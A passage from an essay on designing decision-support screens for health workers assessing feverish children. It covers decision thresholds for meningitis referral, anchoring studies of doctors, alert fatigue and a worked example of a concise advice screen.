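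Software can supply the probability instead, but small probabilities are hard for software to estimate too. A district would have to follow up about 750 similar children to tell a 2% probability from a 1% probability with 95% confidence. For meningitis, a published rate from a nearby hospital, adjusted for the child's signs, may be a better starting point than a language model's percentage.

### Asking for a decision instead

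Doctors' choices about what to do may be more consistent than their estimates of probability. In *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors*, Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007) sent family doctors in Iowa a description of a woman who might have a blood clot in the lung. They asked half the doctors whether the chance was more or less than 1%, and the others whether it was more or less than 90%. The doctors then gave their own estimates, which averaged 23% in the first group and 53% in the second. But the groups did not differ in their choices among waiting, testing, and treating or admitting her. Telling some of the doctors that a patients' group would review their answers did not reduce the effect of the first question on their estimates.

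The threshold model could explain this. A clot in the lung can kill, so testing may be right at a probability of either 23% or 53%, and 112 of 174 doctors did choose a test as their strongest step. If so, an anchor could still change decisions about a probability close to a threshold, such as the child's 2%. The three-step scale was also too coarse to show small differences.

De Alencastro, Locatelli and colleagues (2020), in *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease*, found something similar among 287 general practitioners in Switzerland and the United States. Only 29% of their estimates for appendicitis and 39% for strep throat were in the right range. Most of the wrong estimates for appendicitis were too low, so doctors don't always overestimate. The researchers conclude that the doctors' decisions usually followed the recommendations. In their figures, the decision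 matched the recommended one exactly in about two-thirds of cases, which is better than the estimates but not reassuring. These studies support asking the worker "Would you refer this child?" before showing advice, rather than making the worker type in a percentage.

### Too many flags

At a 1% threshold, 99 of every 100 flags on children right at the threshold will be false alarms, even if the software works perfectly. Workers who see enough false alarms may stop responding to flags, as the officers at Penda's clinics did when their software raised alerts too readily. The formula does not account for this because it treats each child separately.

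In an invented clinic, 10 children have strong signs and a 30% chance each of meningitis (3 cases), and another 200 have a 1.5% chance each (3 more cases). Acting on a flag gains 99 units if the child has meningitis and loses 1 if not. If the software flags only the 10 and workers act on 90% of the flags, the clinic gains 0.9 × (3 × 99 − 7), or 261 units. If it flags all 210 and workers, tired of false alarms, act on only half, the clinic gains 0.5 × (6 × 99 − 204), or 195. Flagging the extra 200 makes the result worse even though each of them is above the threshold for action. It would help only if workers still acted on at least 67% of all the flags.

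Naming a dangerous illness has a drawback even without an alarm. In the head-scan experiment, students who saw serious diagnoses by name recommended a scan more often. A sensible compromise is to interrupt the worker only when a danger sign is present, and otherwise to print the dangerous illness on a separate, unobtrusive line.

### Who should apply the threshold

The software can do the arithmetic the same way for every child, but only the worker knows that the bridge is down or that the family can't pay for the bus. Neither the software nor the worker should set B and H alone during a consultation. A district could set a default threshold in advance, the software could apply it, and the worker could overrule it for a stated reason such as "no transport until tomorrow". The screen would then have to offer a plan for that case, such as antibiotic injections at the clinic.

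Software could go further and show only the action, without probabilities. This suits young infants. *Treatment of Infections in Young Infants in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* explains that WHO's rules use one set of signs for all serious bacterial infections because their signs overlap and each infection is rare. In the study behind those rules, the signs identified 87% of severe infections and correctly ruled them out in 54% of the other infants.

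But an instruction to refer looks the same for a child with a 2% chance of meningitis and one with a 34% chance. If the clinic has one seat in a vehicle, the worker can't tell which child should get it, and a specialist on the radio can't see whether the software has overlooked something. Uniform rules can also hide differences in risk. According to *Association of clinical signs of possible serious bacterial infections*, WHO's rules gave nearly all the danger signs in young infants equal weight for referral, although some carried a much lower risk of death. Baqui and colleagues tested three of those lower-risk signs in a trial and found that infants with only one of them could safely stay out of hospital.

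### One screen for the child

This screen is for a health worker who has entered fever, cough and fast breathing and nothing else:

1. Do now: check for danger signs (stiff neck, convulsion, very sleepy, cannot drink, vomits everything). If there is any, or you cannot check, give first doses and send to hospital, even if the child then seems better.
2. Not ruled out: meningitis, 2 in 100 children like this.
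3. Likely: malaria 45 in 100, pneumonia 40 in 100. These include 15 with both.
4. Something else, including meningitis: 30 in 100. Think again if the malaria test is negative, the child gets worse, or there is no improvement in three days.
5. Next, if no danger sign: malaria test. Treat malaria if positive. Give amoxicillin either way.

The screen has 103 words and takes about 26 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. No study has tested it as a whole.

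| Line | What supports it | What rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Do now | 2% is above the 1% threshold, and checking the signs first does better than referring everyone. In Uganda, the commonest reason for not going was that the child had improved. | The ratio of 99 to 1, and referring a child whom nobody can examine |
| Not ruled out | Redelmeier's doctors gave unnamed illnesses too little probability. | Putting an unlikely illness above likely ones, and naming only one danger |
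| Likely | Counts with one denominator are easy to compare, and the 15 shows that the illnesses can occur together. | Leaving out ranges and bars |
| Something else | A negative malaria test raises it from 30 to 55 in 100. WHO's chart has the family return after three days. | Showing a number at all, since models estimate this one worst |
| Next | The malaria test changes the list more than any other quick check. | Testing before treating for malaria |

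The judgement in the last row can be disputed. Bisoffi and colleagues put the test-treatment threshold for young children at about 3%, so by their figures a worker should treat a child with a 45% chance of malaria without testing. But their formulas include only deaths and the costs of drugs and tests. WHO requires the test partly to avoid overusing the drugs. A negative result also lets the worker know to keep looking for the cause of the illness, which may be worth more to this child than the price of the test.

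The line about meningitis must stay when the malaria test is positive. In the invented table no child has both diseases, but Obiero and colleagues found malaria parasites in 14 of 98 children with meningitis. By their figures, a positive malaria test lowers the child's probability of meningitis only from 2% to about 1.5%. The danger signs are therefore the most informative check for deciding on referral, and the malaria test for everything else.

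For a parent on the phone, or a worker with no time to read, the same advice fits in one sentence: "If the child is very sleepy, has a stiff neck, has a convulsion, cannot drink, or vomits everything, go to hospital now; if not, test for malaria and treat it if the test is positive, give amoxicillin whatever the result, and return at once if the child gets worse."

The sentence keeps nearly every action but leaves out all the probabilities and the word "meningitis". Omitting "meningitis" is also a judgement, because the word might frighten a parent into going to hospital needlessly or persuade one to go in time.
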